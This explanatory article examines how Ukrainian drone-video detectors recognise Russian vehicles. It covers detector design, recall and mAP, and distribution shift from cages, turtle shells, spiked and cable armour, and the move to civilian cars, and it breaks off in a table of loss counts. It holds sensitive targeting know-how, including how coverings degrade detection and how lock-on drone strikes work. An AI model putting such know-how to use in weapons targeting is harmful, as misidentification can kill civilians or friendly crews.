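# Improvised Russian vehicle modifications and the Ukrainian AI models that must recognise them

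## How a detector learns what a vehicle looks like, and what distribution shift is

Since 2021 Russian forces have kept changing the look of their vehicles. Crews have fixed metal cages over tank turrets and built sheet-metal shells around whole tanks, the so-called turtle tanks. Assault troops have started using motorcycles and civilian cars, and in 2026 some units painted their trucks in stripes. Most of these changes seem to have been responses to Ukrainian drones, made without recognition software in mind. But during the same war Ukraine built software that finds Russian vehicles in drone video, and trained it on pictures of vehicles as they looked at the time. How much a cage or a coat of paint affects detection depends on how the software works.

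### From a video frame to an alert

The software is a detector: a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A class is one of a fixed list of categories, such as tank, truck or car, which the developers choose before training. The score is a number between 0 and 1. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of what happens to detectors when they move to new surroundings, write the whole operation as a function from an image x to a set of detections:

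f(x) = {(b₁, c₁, s₁), …, (bₙ, cₙ, sₙ)}

Here b is a box, c a class and s a score, and n differs from image to image.

A full high-definition frame from a reconnaissance drone is a grid of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, so the detector starts from about six million numbers. Video brings thirty or more such frames every second, which makes live analysis computationally demanding, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Many detectors shrink the frame first to save time. If the frame shrinks to a third of its width, a tank 45 pixels long becomes 15 pixels long and loses most of the detail a person would use to identify it.

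The numbers then pass through a stack of layers called the backbone. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before. Early filters tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or a round turret with a barrel. These responses are the learned features, which no programmer writes. People supply training images in which they have labelled objects with a box and a class. The model produces its own boxes and classes, a formula measures how far they are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal weights to reduce that error slightly. After many rounds, the filters respond to whatever separated tanks from trucks, and both from empty fields, in those particular images. That may be the barrel, but it may equally be the shadow, the track marks or the road, because training reinforces any feature that reduces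 the error. Deshmukh and colleagues stress that detection depends on context, so a car in a street and the same car in a parking lot are different problems for a detector.

After the backbone, a part called the neck combines features from several scales, and the heads turn the result into boxes and scores. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a recent open-source detector with this layout. Its default head outputs at most 300 detections per image, each with six numbers (four for the box, one for the score and one for the class). Its training procedure also has a rule for matching tiny objects to their labels, which is useful for vehicles filmed from high up. Many other detectors produce several overlapping boxes for one vehicle and need a clean-up step. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same model, explains that this step keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box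 that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats. YOLO26 avoids the step by learning to give one box per object. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build heavily on open-source vision models, so this public design is a fair guide to the general layout, though not necessarily to any particular system.

Finally, the program applies a confidence threshold, and the operator sees only the boxes that pass it. If the developers set the threshold at 0.5, the program discards a box with a score of 0.45 and shows the operator a box with a score of 0.55 as an alert.

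### Recall, precision and mAP@50

Developers test a detector on a validation set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Suppose the set contains 100 vehicles, and the detector finds 80 of them but also raises 20 false alerts on things like haystacks and wrecks. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, here 80/100 = 0.8. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8.

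Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. With a lower threshold, the same detector might find 90 of the vehicles and raise 60 false alerts, for a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6. The better setting depends on how the alerts are used. An analyst with time to check each alert may prefer the lower threshold, while a drone that will act on the alert needs the higher one.

Researchers therefore like a measure that covers all thresholds. If a validation set contains four tanks, the detector's "tank" boxes, ranked from highest score to lowest, might be two hits, a false alert and a third hit, with the fourth tank never found. Precision at each hit is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed tank counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. This is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Averaging this value over all classes gives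 mean average precision, or mAP.

The "50" in mAP@50 means that a predicted box must overlap the labelled box by at least 0.5 to count as a hit. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 by 20 pixels and the prediction sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 600 and the total area 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the box counts as a hit. At 20 pixels too far, the overlap falls to 0.33 and the box counts as a false alert. For a vehicle 15 pixels long, an error of a few pixels is enough to turn a hit into a false alert.

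A single mAP can hide a large failure in one class. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that a gain in one part of a detector can hide a failure in another. If a detector scores 0.8 on each of ten classes and one class then falls to 0.2, the mAP falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. A failure within a class can be even harder to see. If 5 of the 100 tanks in a validation set are covered by improvised shells and the detector misses all five, recall for tanks drops by at most five percentage points.

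The best-known public figure for the Ukrainian system has the same weakness. In 2025, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine stated in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that Avengers, its recognition project, identifies 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and needs 2.2 seconds for a single unit. In August 2026, the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* again gave 70%, but of "all enemy targets". Both figures look like recall. Neither comes with a precision, a threshold or a description of the test images, and a detector that raised many false alarms could also reach 70%. The two percentages may well describe different video as well as different targets, since the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) counted 50,000 streams a month from fixed-wing drones, while the 2026 statement gives more than 100,000 from drones in general.

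### Distribution shift

A result on the validation set carries over to the front only if the front supplies the same sort of images. Distribution shift is the name for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. To see what can differ, let x be the picture of one object and y its correct class. P(x, y) is then the probability that a picture and a class turn up together, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that follows students' progress, gives the compact version of the standard decomposition:

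P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) describes which pictures occur, and P(y) describes how common each class is. P(y|x) is the correct class for a given picture, written as a probability because some pictures are ambiguous. P(x|y) describes what members of a class look like. Each kind of shift changes one of these and keeps another fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses, is a model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Tanks under metal shells are another example. Images of them never used to occur and are now common, but anyone who knows what is under the shell will still label the vehicle a tank.

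This can still cause errors, because a real model has learned the right answers only for pictures similar to its training images. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of change in P(y|x) is undefined where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, because the old data give no answer there to compare with. The labeller's knowledge about shells is correct, but the training data don't contain it. Researchers call pictures that resemble nothing in the training data out of distribution. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes near shifts from far ones, mainly by how hard they are to deal with. A light cage that leaves the hull and barrel in view is presumably a near shift, and a shell that hides everything down to the tracks a far one.

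A covariate shift can occur even if the enemy changes nothing. According to CSIS, the volunteers who later became the Avengers team trained their first models in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the team turned to drone video. The tanks were the same, but the angles, resolutions and object sizes were different, and the old models became much less useful.

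**Label shift** is a change in the mix of classes, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. Fewer tanks and more motorcycles would be an example. It changes a detector's precision and overall recall even though no single vehicle has become harder to recognise. Suppose a week of video contains 1,000 objects, 100 of them tanks, and the detector finds 80 of the tanks and mistakes 2% of everything else for a tank. That makes 18 false alerts and a precision of 80/98, or 0.82. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects are tanks, the same detector finds 8 and raises about 20 false alerts, so its precision falls to 0.29. For recall, suppose the detector finds 80% of tanks and 40% of motorcycles (invented figures, but small objects are generally harder to detect). It then finds 72% of a force with four tanks to every motorcycle, but 48% of a force with four motorcycles to every tank.

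**Concept shift** changes P(y|x), so the same picture now has a different right answer. A grey hatchback on a track near the front looks the same from above whoever is in it, but once Russian troops begin to use such cars, it is more likely to carry soldiers. Whether this causes a concept shift for the detector depends on its list of classes. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module that CSIS describes, has classes for infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. "Civilian automobile" is still the right label for the hatchback, but the person who receives the alert has to decide whether the car carries soldiers. If a detector had a class called "enemy vehicle" instead, its old labels would now be wrong for some cars and right for others that look identical. Confusing the two can kill civilians. More pictures of hatchbacks cannot resolve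 the ambiguity, but the place, the time and the car's behaviour might.

The line between covariate and concept shift is less firm than the definitions suggest. For example, in low-resolution images taken from directly above, a rectangle of corrugated metal in a field used to be a shed, but now it is occasionally a tank.

A vehicle for which no class exists does not fit this scheme well. A detector scores only the classes on its list, so if the list contains cars and trucks but no buggies, a buggy comes out as a car or as background. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that adapt a detector to new surroundings without new labels. These methods push unfamiliar objects into familiar classes, which can make the problem worse. A program can flag some unfamiliar objects as strange, but *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*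 notes that new classes are harder to flag the more they have in common with known ones. A buggy is likely to be hard to flag because it has a lot in common with a car.

Authors name the kinds of shift differently, which can mislead anyone who compares papers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts it under concept shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses a new class as an example of label shift. The kinds of shift also occur together in practice. A battalion that loses tanks, fits shells over the remaining ones and sends its infantry forward in cars produces all of them within a month.

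### No box, wrong class, low score

If a tank in a shell crosses the frame and no "tank" alert appears, the operator cannot tell which of three possible causes is responsible. Each calls for a different fix.

The detector may have drawn no box around the tank. Deshmukh and colleagues divide detection into two stages. The first proposes regions of the image where an object might be, and the second classifies each region and adjusts its box. If the shell blends into the ground so well that the first stage proposes no region, improving the second stage cannot help, because it never receives the part of the image containing the tank. The developers need to retrain the parts of the model that propose regions, using new labelled images.

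The detector may also draw a good box around a tank but classify it as a truck. The consequences depend on how the result is used. An analyst watching the feed will look at the box anyway and correct the class. An automatic count will include one tank too few and one truck too many, and a drone set to look for tanks will fly past it. Relabelling addresses this error directly by adding or correcting labels so that the training data include the new kind of vehicle.

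The remaining possibility is that the box and class were both right but the score was 0.35, below a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold fixes this immediately but lets through more false alerts. The scores may also have become unreliable. In a well-calibrated detector, boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues report that this relation often breaks under distribution shift, so that correct boxes get low scores and wrong ones get high scores. A new threshold that suits shelled tanks may therefore work poorly for everything else.

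A detector without a separate proposal stage scores many positions in the image, so a missing box and a low score differ only in degree. If a tank scores 0.01, any threshold low enough to include it would also include hundreds of bushes with the same score, making the output unusable.

Recall combines all of these stages into one number, so Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring them separately: how many real objects receive a proposal, how often the class is right when the model is given the true box, how far off the boxes are, and how well scores match outcomes. If recall on shelled tanks fell from 0.8 to 0.5, these measures would show whether developers could recover most of the loss in an afternoon by changing a threshold or would have to collect more pictures.

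### Where Ukraine uses recognition, and why lock-on is different

Much of the recognition takes place far from the drone. DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map and battle-management system, includes a video service called VEZHA, where several operators can watch one drone feed and log what they find. According to CSIS, the models rank feeds by activity so that people do not spend hours on empty fields, and the team saves further automatic analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage that people cannot interpret by eye. At the time of its interviews, people still did most of the classifying and logging. If a model misses a tank, an analyst may still spot it, provided that the feed reaches one.

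Recognition also runs on the drone, on a small computer beside the camera. The software finds an object, classifies it and tracks it from frame to frame. CSIS gives an average range of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. But *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones, the small attack craft that a pilot steers through a video link, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many of these drones still carry cheap analogue ones. With either kind of camera, a target at long range is only a handful of pixels, so losing even a little detail to a disguise makes it harder to recognise.

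The most established use is lock-on tracking, which requires less of the software. The pilot finds the target, identifies it and marks it, and the drone flies the last stretch alone. CSIS watched The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrate this. The pilot saw a moving truck in the zoomed picture and flipped a switch, a red square closed around the truck, and one algorithm followed it while another flew the drone. With this guidance, jamming near the target no longer matters much. *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that a newly approved drone with the company's module completes its attack after lock-on even if the pilot loses the link. CSIS estimates that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

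A tracker of this kind can follow a target without knowing its class because it compares each new frame with a stored image of that target. At lock-on it stores the patch of image inside the square. In the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, it searches nearby for the patch that matches best, moves the square there and updates the stored image. The training images of tanks therefore matter little. A turtle tank looks unlike any tank in a 2022 dataset, but its appearance changes very little from one frame to the next, and a large angular shell on open ground may even be easier to follow than a low hull. The Institute for the Study of War similarly says that the drone stores the image of a target and can follow it when it moves, but a person has to tell one target from another.

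Lock-on can also fail. The institute mentions footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, an attack drone with a lock-on mode, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. The cause is unknown, but a tracker that updates its stored patch can take in a little background with each frame until it is following the background. Trackers do worse when a target resembles its surroundings, whether or not it looks like a tank. Lock-on also isn't completely independent of training data. The Fourth Law's system uses a separate neural network to refine the target's outline, and a network that learned outlines from ordinary vehicles could do worse on unusual ones.

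The balance between the two techniques is shifting. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets on their own. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units now fly a drone from The Fourth Law's founder, which NPR calls autonomous. The ministry's statement of August 2026 lists two common uses for models trained on Avengers data. In the first, an operator acquires the target and the drone corrects its own final approach. In the second, the drone enters an assigned area and detects a target without a pilot, so the model has to recognise the tank under the shell.

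## How cages, sheds and spikes changed the look of Russian armour from above

From above, most bare Russian tanks look alike. A T-72's hull is about 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide, with a rounded turret near the middle and a gun barrel that reaches past the front. The engine deck behind the turret is a flat area of grilles that looks bright in a thermal camera when the engine is hot. The turret roof is a little over 2 metres above the ground, so the tank casts a short shadow.

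At long range, some of these cues disappear even on an uncovered tank. When the tank is 45 pixels long, each pixel covers about 16 cm, and the barrel is little more than a pixel wide. At 15 pixels, each pixel covers 47 cm and the barrel may not be visible, but the turret still spans about five pixels. Hiding the turret should therefore matter at ranges where hiding the barrel makes no difference. This is only an inference, since photographs can establish what a covering hides but not how a detector responds to it, and no published work shows which cues the Ukrainian detectors use.

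### Roof grilles and factory cages

Russian units first put metal grilles over tank turrets between June and August 2021, according to European Security & Defence's *Countering the drone threat to heavy armour* (2026). *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea* (Newdick, 2021) describes T-72B3s with grilles on manoeuvres that summer and a T-80 with one in occupied Crimea in November. The varied designs and some unpainted parts suggested to Newdick that the units had built the grilles without a factory pattern. Ripley (2022) reported that Russian television that December showed several T-72B3s of an airborne division on a Crimean training range with mesh screens raised above their turrets.

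The grilles were probably a response to the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijani drones had attacked Armenian armour from above to great effect. By 2021 Ukraine also operated the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, one of the drones Azerbaijan had used. A grille is meant to set off or damage a warhead before it touches the roof. Newdick thought the main targets were bombs dropped from drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive. Some observers also expected the grilles to protect against the Javelin, an American missile that strikes from above. But in December 2021 the Ukrainian army easily destroyed a vehicle under a replica of the Russian cage with a Javelin, according to *Russian tanks in Ukraine are sprouting cages*, a piece featuring an analyst from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Western observers began calling the structures "cope cages".

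From directly above, a grille of this kind covers the round turret with a rectangle of bars but leaves the barrel, most of the hull and the engine deck in view. From a lower angle, a camera can see the turret under the grille. The change in appearance was probably a mild covariate shift for a detector trained on bare tanks.

The cages then grew and spread to other vehicles. The War Zone's *Russian tank debuts cope cage covered in explosive reactive armor* describes them on TOS-1 rocket launchers and old T-62 tanks, including one cage that a crew covered with reactive armour, blocks of explosive that go off against an incoming warhead. Since 2023, according to the defence publisher Janes, factories have fitted the T-72B3M and T-80BVM with a uniform kit called the *krisha*, or roof. The National Interest's *Russia's Old T-80 Tank Is Getting Drone Protection for Ukraine War* describes a batch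 of T-80BVMs with factory screens and nets over both the turret and the engine compartment. In May 2024, the Russian news site www1.ru described a T-90M with solid plates over the turret and a similar roof over the engine deck. From overhead, the two roofs hide two of the tank's clearest features, although its barrel still identifies it at close range.

By spring 2025, cages were standard equipment on both sides, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia tests new anti-drone "porcupine" tank. Ukraine's drones still win*. European Security & Defence reports that more than 20 countries had tested cages or used them in combat by 2026. The newest Russian tanks carry a sweeping cage that English speakers call the "Tsar Tent", according to *Mehr als nur ein Drohnenabwehrkäfig* (2026) on the German defence site hartpunkt.

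Factory-made kits don't stay uniform, so relabelling is harder than it would be if pictures of one kit applied to every tank that carries it. A Russian military spokesperson quoted by Kyiv Post admitted that the structures bend and break in use. Newer designs also move. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's tanks can finally shoot through their drone armor. Ukraine noticed* (2026) describes blueprints, reportedly from the Omsk tank plant, for a cage with a hinge in the middle. The crew can fold the front half back to free the gun, so a single tank has two outlines. A Ukrainian version sits on the base of the turret, so the tank's outline changes whenever the turret turns.

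### Turtle tanks

On 8 April 2024, video from a Ukrainian observation drone appeared online, showing a Russian column near Krasnohorivka, in the Donetsk region, led by a T-72 under a sloping steel shell that covered almost all of it. Ukrainians called the vehicle a turtle tank, and Russians called it the *Tsar Mangal*, after *mangal* (barbecue grill), their slang for a cage. Soldiers on both sides also called it a *sarai* (shed). The fullest dated record of what followed is *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?*, part of a series in which the weapons-history site The Armourer's Bench logged new sightings through that spring. Euromaidan Press later dated the first turtle tanks to 2023, but the Krasnohorivka footage is the earliest dated sighting in that record, and Rogoway (2024), in *Bizarre 'Turtle Tank' Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely*, treated the vehicle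 as new on the day the footage appeared.

The shell was meant to protect against first-person-view (FPV) drones, which can fly under a roof grille at a shallow angle and even enter an open hatch. Welders seem to have built the first one by setting posts at the tank's four corners, joining them with a frame and covering the frame in sheet metal. One white piece at the front looked like part of a panel van's roof. A second shell, seen in mid-April, was made of corrugated metal and closed on all sides. Photographs from 25 April show a third design, with six arches under steel plates and a mesh screen on top. Another tank, which the Russians called "Ferdinand", had red corrugated sheets under a camouflage net.

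Most of these vehicles led assault columns through minefields. They pushed a mine plough or rollers and often carried a radio jammer on the roof. On 5 May, a tank appeared with cages covering the entire outside of its metal shell, and one Russian channel compared it to a poultry farm. The driver of what seems to be the same tank steered using a video monitor made for cars.

The changes to the turret and gun matter most for recognition from above. Many shells stopped the turret from turning, and on one T-62 the builders had welded the frame to the turret. Several tanks in the May footage have no visible gun, and some of those also have no turret. In late May, Russian television showed repair crews working on a damaged T-72 that had no turret and had been fitted with a shell so that it could carry troops. Labellers must decide whether such a vehicle is still a tank. Ukraine's ZIR module has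 classes for both tanks and armoured vehicles, so the training data will be inconsistent if labellers choose differently.

People with good footage also had trouble identifying vehicles. On 16 May, a Russian video blogger showed a vehicle called the "Scorpion", which had mine rollers, a closed front, a sheet-metal awning at the back and no gun. The blogger described it as a captured tank with its turret cut off. After Ukrainian drones hit it a few days later, the open-source group CyberBoroshno suggested that it was an unusual MT-LB, a light tracked carrier less than half the weight of a tank. The Armourer's Bench thought it was more likely a T-62M tank without its gun.

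The idea spread within weeks. A BMP infantry fighting vehicle had a shell by 25 April, and a painted version with chain curtains had appeared near Chasiv Yar, to the north, by the end of the month. A naval infantry brigade had built one with a large white V on its sides by 7 May. The Armourer's Bench took this as a sign that units were copying the idea without central direction. Around the start of 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Check out this super rare Russian T-64 turtle tank* described turtle tanks as commonplace along the whole front, though T-64 versions were rare.

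Workshops have kept changing the design. Some marines welded shipping containers on top of their tanks. Others built bridgelayers, turtle tanks that carry a 15-foot assault bridge on a gantry at the front. These were still in use in November 2026, according to *Russia hasn't given up on its bridge-carrying turtle tank* (Axe, 2026). *Russian T-72 Tanks Don "Turtle-back" Anti-drone Protection* (2026) describes a neater shell of layered lattice and reactive armour that covers up to 70% of the hull and nearly every angle of the turret. *Behold The Explosive-Shell Russian Turtle Tank* (Axe, 2026) reports that one turtle tank in November carried 349 add-on explosive elements.

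### Spikes, cables and branches

In spring 2025, Russian troops attacked towards Troitske, in the Donetsk region, with a BMP covered in long metal bristles meant to set off drones before they reached the hull. Euromaidan Press called the vehicle a porcupine. Ukrainian drones destroyed it in its first known action, possibly through a hatch the crew had left open, so its loss is weak evidence of how well the bristles worked.

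Later versions combined spikes with older ideas. In September 2025, www1.ru (2025) described a T-72B3M that Russians had nicknamed the "Doomsday Tank". It had a full steel shell with room for infantry underneath. Steel rods sticking out of the shell held coils of barbed wire that might catch a drone.

Photographs published on 2 November 2025 show the next form, on a T-80BVM and a T-72B3. Builders had unwound thick cables into wires and wrapped them densely over a cage, covering the top, the rear, part of the front and the running gear. Russian troops called these tanks "hedgehogs", according to Khomenko's *Russia Turns Tanks Into "Steel Hedgehogs" to Survive Ukraine's FPV Drone Attacks*. The wires are meant to break propellers, tangle the drone's frame and keep the warhead from going off properly. Euromaidan Press' *Russia mastered drone-proofing its tanks* reports that they stick out by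 30 cm or more and look like hair from a distance. It describes the cables as aluminium, while Khomenko's article and Militarnyi's *Assault "Hedgehogs"* describe them as steel.

The "dandelion" followed almost at once. In November 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's next drone-beating tech* (2025) covered a Russian patent application for it, which describes flexible rods joined into tree-like structures. By early January 2026, a T-90M had been photographed with one fitted. Field engineers had made umbrellas from unravelled cable and held them far out from the tank on long legs, according to www1.ru's *The dandelion-shaped protection for the T-90M "Proryv" tank has officially entered service* (2026). The crew can see and aim the gun through the open structure. Most recently, Axe (2026) described vehicles covered in green nylon nets, including a BMP-3, in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*.

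The nicknames don't reliably indicate a vehicle's shape. The Armourer's Bench used "porcupine" in May 2024 for a turtle tank with cages on its shell, a year before the bristled BMP. Russian soldiers have also used "hedgehog" for UAZ vans with welded spikes. A team that sorted its training images by nickname would group quite different vehicles together.

It is unclear how common the newer coverings are. Euromaidan Press wrote that hedgehog armour was in daily use by the turn of the year, but that is an impression, as there is no count of the vehicles carrying it. There is even less evidence for dandelions, mainly the patent and the first photographs.

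### What the coverings hide and add

The photographs support the following list of changes in ordinary daylight video.

| Covering | Cues it hides from above | Cues it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Roof grille, from 2021 | Turret roof | Rectangle of bars over the turret |
| Factory cage, from 2023 | Turret and often the engine deck | Larger, more regular lattice |
| Turtle shell, from April 2024 | Turret, hull edges, engine deck and often the barrel | Broad metal surfaces, straight edges, longer shadow, usually a plough or rollers in front |
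| Cages or nets over a shell | The shell's own flat surfaces and edges | Rough texture, sometimes close to that of vegetation |
| Spikes and cables, from 2025 | Hull edges and running gear | Blurred, hairy outline |
| Dandelion umbrellas, from early 2026 | Parts of the turret and hull, through an open mesh | Thin fringe well outside the hull |

A detector can distinguish bars and wires a few centimetres thick only at close range, where the image has enough resolution to show them. Further away, each pixel averages the metal with whatever is behind it, so a mesh looks like a grey haze through which the turret may still show. Sheet metal hides the turret at any distance.

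With the sun 30° above the horizon, a tank 2.2 metres high casts a shadow of 2.2/tan 30°, or about 3.8 metres. A shell that raises the top to 3.5 metres lengthens the shadow to about 6.1 metres, nearly the length of the hull. The shell's sloping roof also gives the shadow straight edges in place of the distinctive outline of the turret and barrel. A detector that had learned to use tank shadows would lose that cue, and one that had learned to ignore buildings might ignore the shell too.

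A dandelion also makes it unclear where the vehicle ends. Suppose the umbrellas reach 1.5 metres beyond a 7 by 3.6 metre hull on every side. A box around the hull has an area of about 25 square metres, and a box around everything has 66. If the labeller draws the large box and the detector draws the small one, the overlap is 25/66, or 0.38. The test that requires an overlap of 0.5 would count the prediction as a false alert, even though the detector had found the tank. Such disagreements could cause part of any measured drop, unless the developers set a rule for drawing the boxes.

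Heat is the least documented cue. A thermal camera records the temperature of the surface facing it, so a metal sheet over the engine deck should hide the hot grilles until the sheet warms up. A mesh should hide much less, and hot exhaust can still escape at the open ends of the shell. One of the few thermal videos in the record, from 2 May 2024, shows a tank carrying troops. The Armourer's Bench could make out the shell's profile in it but not how the shell was built.

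Almost all of these effects were by-products. The builders chose sheets, bars and wires to stop explosives, and accepted that these would blind crews and fix guns in place. One exception was the camouflage nets that crews draped over cages, partly to make it harder for drone pilots to pick a point to hit. In 2023, RUSI's *Meatgrinder* reported that thermal camouflage, together with other modifications and changes in tactics, had made Russian tanks significantly harder to detect at long range. That finding covers all the measures combined, so it doesn't show how much cages contributed. Paint and tyres were also used to try to confuse image recognition, but on different targets.

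### How well the coverings protect

The most widely quoted figures come from *Turtle Tanks: From Their Evolution to Why They are a Dead End*, an April 2026 article by Jakub Janovsky, a Czech analyst who runs the Oryx list of vehicle losses. *Turtle Tanks Are An Evolutionary Dead End* (Axe, 2026) reports his estimate that a turtle tank with all the latest additions can take as many as 15 FPV hits before it suffers serious damage, and that destroying it completely might take 50 FPV drones. He puts this at "two to five times" the usual number for a normal tank. Others have repeated the claim that turtle tanks survive five times as many strikes, but that is the top of his range. If the ratio refers to complete destruction, an ordinary tank would take 10 to 25 drones to destroy.

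Levin's summary of the same article, in *Turtle Tanks Lost The War* (2026), gives 10 to 15 drones to immobilise a turtle tank and 30 to 50 to destroy it. The two summaries give nearly the same numbers, but Axe's lower figure is for hits and Levin's is for drones, which could be a large difference. According to European Security & Defence, the Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi said in December 2024 that 20–40% of FPV drones strike their target with a recorded result, though some specialists consider even this too high. At Brovdi's rates, 15 hits would take between 38 and 75 drones.

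Individual cases suggest the same thing, but the reports come from people with an interest in them. A Russian channel claimed in May 2024 that 40 drones had attacked one turtle tank and only 8 had damaged it, and credited the tank's jammer. The Ukrainian group Deep State said of a porcupine tank in summer 2025 that it was hard to find a weak spot, and it took more than 70 strikes to knock it out. European Security & Defence notes that a mine or artillery typically stops a vehicle before drones finish it off, and that footage alone often cannot show which weapon did the critical damage. Any count of drone strikes will also include some on tanks whose crews had already left.

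The added protection is also heavy, and a heavy shell can burn out a tank's transmission within 10 km, according to Euromaidan Press. Janovsky considers turtle tanks a dead end because their crews can barely see, manoeuvre or aim, and because Ukraine now makes enough drones to use dozens on one vehicle. Axe (2026) reports in *To kill a Russian vehicle in one hit* that by November 2026 a Ukrainian battalion had begun attacking single armoured vehicles with much larger fixed-wing drones.

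None of these figures measures recognition. If anything, they suggest that human pilots had little trouble finding the vehicles, since they hit one tank 70 times.

### Easier to find?

The coverings may have made Russian tanks easier to spot. Jeffrey Edmonds, who once served in an American Abrams tank, told Business Insider that Soviet-style tanks are small and hard to see, and that the cages partly cancel this advantage. The Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks*, by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, similarly describes turtle tanks as large, slow and unwieldy.

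The first one survived the attack of early April, but Ukrainian drones followed it back to its base. CyberBoroshno reportedly compared the location with a video that Russians had posted from inside the building. Ukrainian artillery struck the base, and footage shared on 9 April appears to show the tank in the wreckage. Its odd shape probably helped the analysts, who could be fairly sure that both videos showed the same tank.

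The shell might also help a retrained detector. A shell of 8 by 4.5 metres covers about 40% more pixels than a bare T-72 hull, and the rollers in front are another useful cue. An old model may already draw a box around such an object but get the class wrong, in which case new labels would fix much of the problem.

Turtle tanks have no standard design, so a detector trained on pictures of ten shells may not recognise the eleventh. Farm buildings also have corrugated roofs, so a detector that reports every metal rectangle will raise many false alerts. A covering does not show which side a vehicle belongs to. Ukrainian troops had put hedgehog armour on a tank and an American M-113 carrier within about two months of its first appearance on the Russian side, and *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (Axe, 2026) describes a Ukrainian hedgehog tank in combat in October.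 A detector that learned to treat this wire armour as a sign of a Russian vehicle would endanger Ukrainian crews.

### Limits of the photographic record

The Armourer's Bench warns that the available images show a fraction of what happens at the front, and they are unlikely to be a fair sample. Soldiers and journalists prefer images of strange vehicles to images of ordinary ones. Ukrainian units mostly publish their successes, so a tank that crossed a field unnoticed does not appear in their videos. These missing tanks are the ones that would show whether a covering works as a disguise.

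Counting sightings doesn't give the number of vehicles, because the same wrecks reappear in new clips days later. The Armourer's Bench could not tell whether the second turtle tank at Krasnohorivka was a new vehicle or the first one rebuilt.

The pictures also differ from the images a detector receives. Many of the clearest were taken at eye level in workshops and show welds and struts that would not be visible from a drone. Drone footage has the right angle but is often too coarse for even an experienced observer to work out the shape of the shell. The clips that units release rarely, if ever, include a detector's boxes and scores, and without these a viewer cannot tell whether a model missed the "Scorpion", classified it as a truck, or detected it with a score too low to reach the operator.

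## The move from armour to civilian cars, motorcycles and buggies

While some Russian crews were welding shells onto their tanks, other units stopped taking armour into assaults and attacked on motorcycles and quad bikes, in ordinary cars and vans, and in buggies. The change began in late 2024, according to *ISW*, a Euromaidan Press article on an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War. These vehicles pose different recognition problems from a tank under a welded shell. Many look the same as they did in peacetime, but some are very small, some may have no class in a detector built to find armour, and a picture often can't show who is inside.

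### What the loss counts include

There is no public count of the vehicles Russia sends into assaults, so the best guide to the mix is the record of losses. The longest series comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, which publishes running totals every day. The totals have separate lines for tanks, armoured fighting vehicles such as troop carriers, and "vehicles and fuel tanks", which covers other motor vehicles.

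| Period | Tanks | Armoured fighting vehicles | Vehicles and fuel tanks | Other vehicles per armoured one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,029 | 6,075 | 4,720 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 2,948 | 5,005 | 6,610 | 0.8 |
| 2024 | 3,678 | 8,951 | 21,345 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 1,816 | 3,806 | 39,743 | 7.1 |
| 1 January to 5 December 2026 | 1,055 | 2,260 | 112,974 | 34 |

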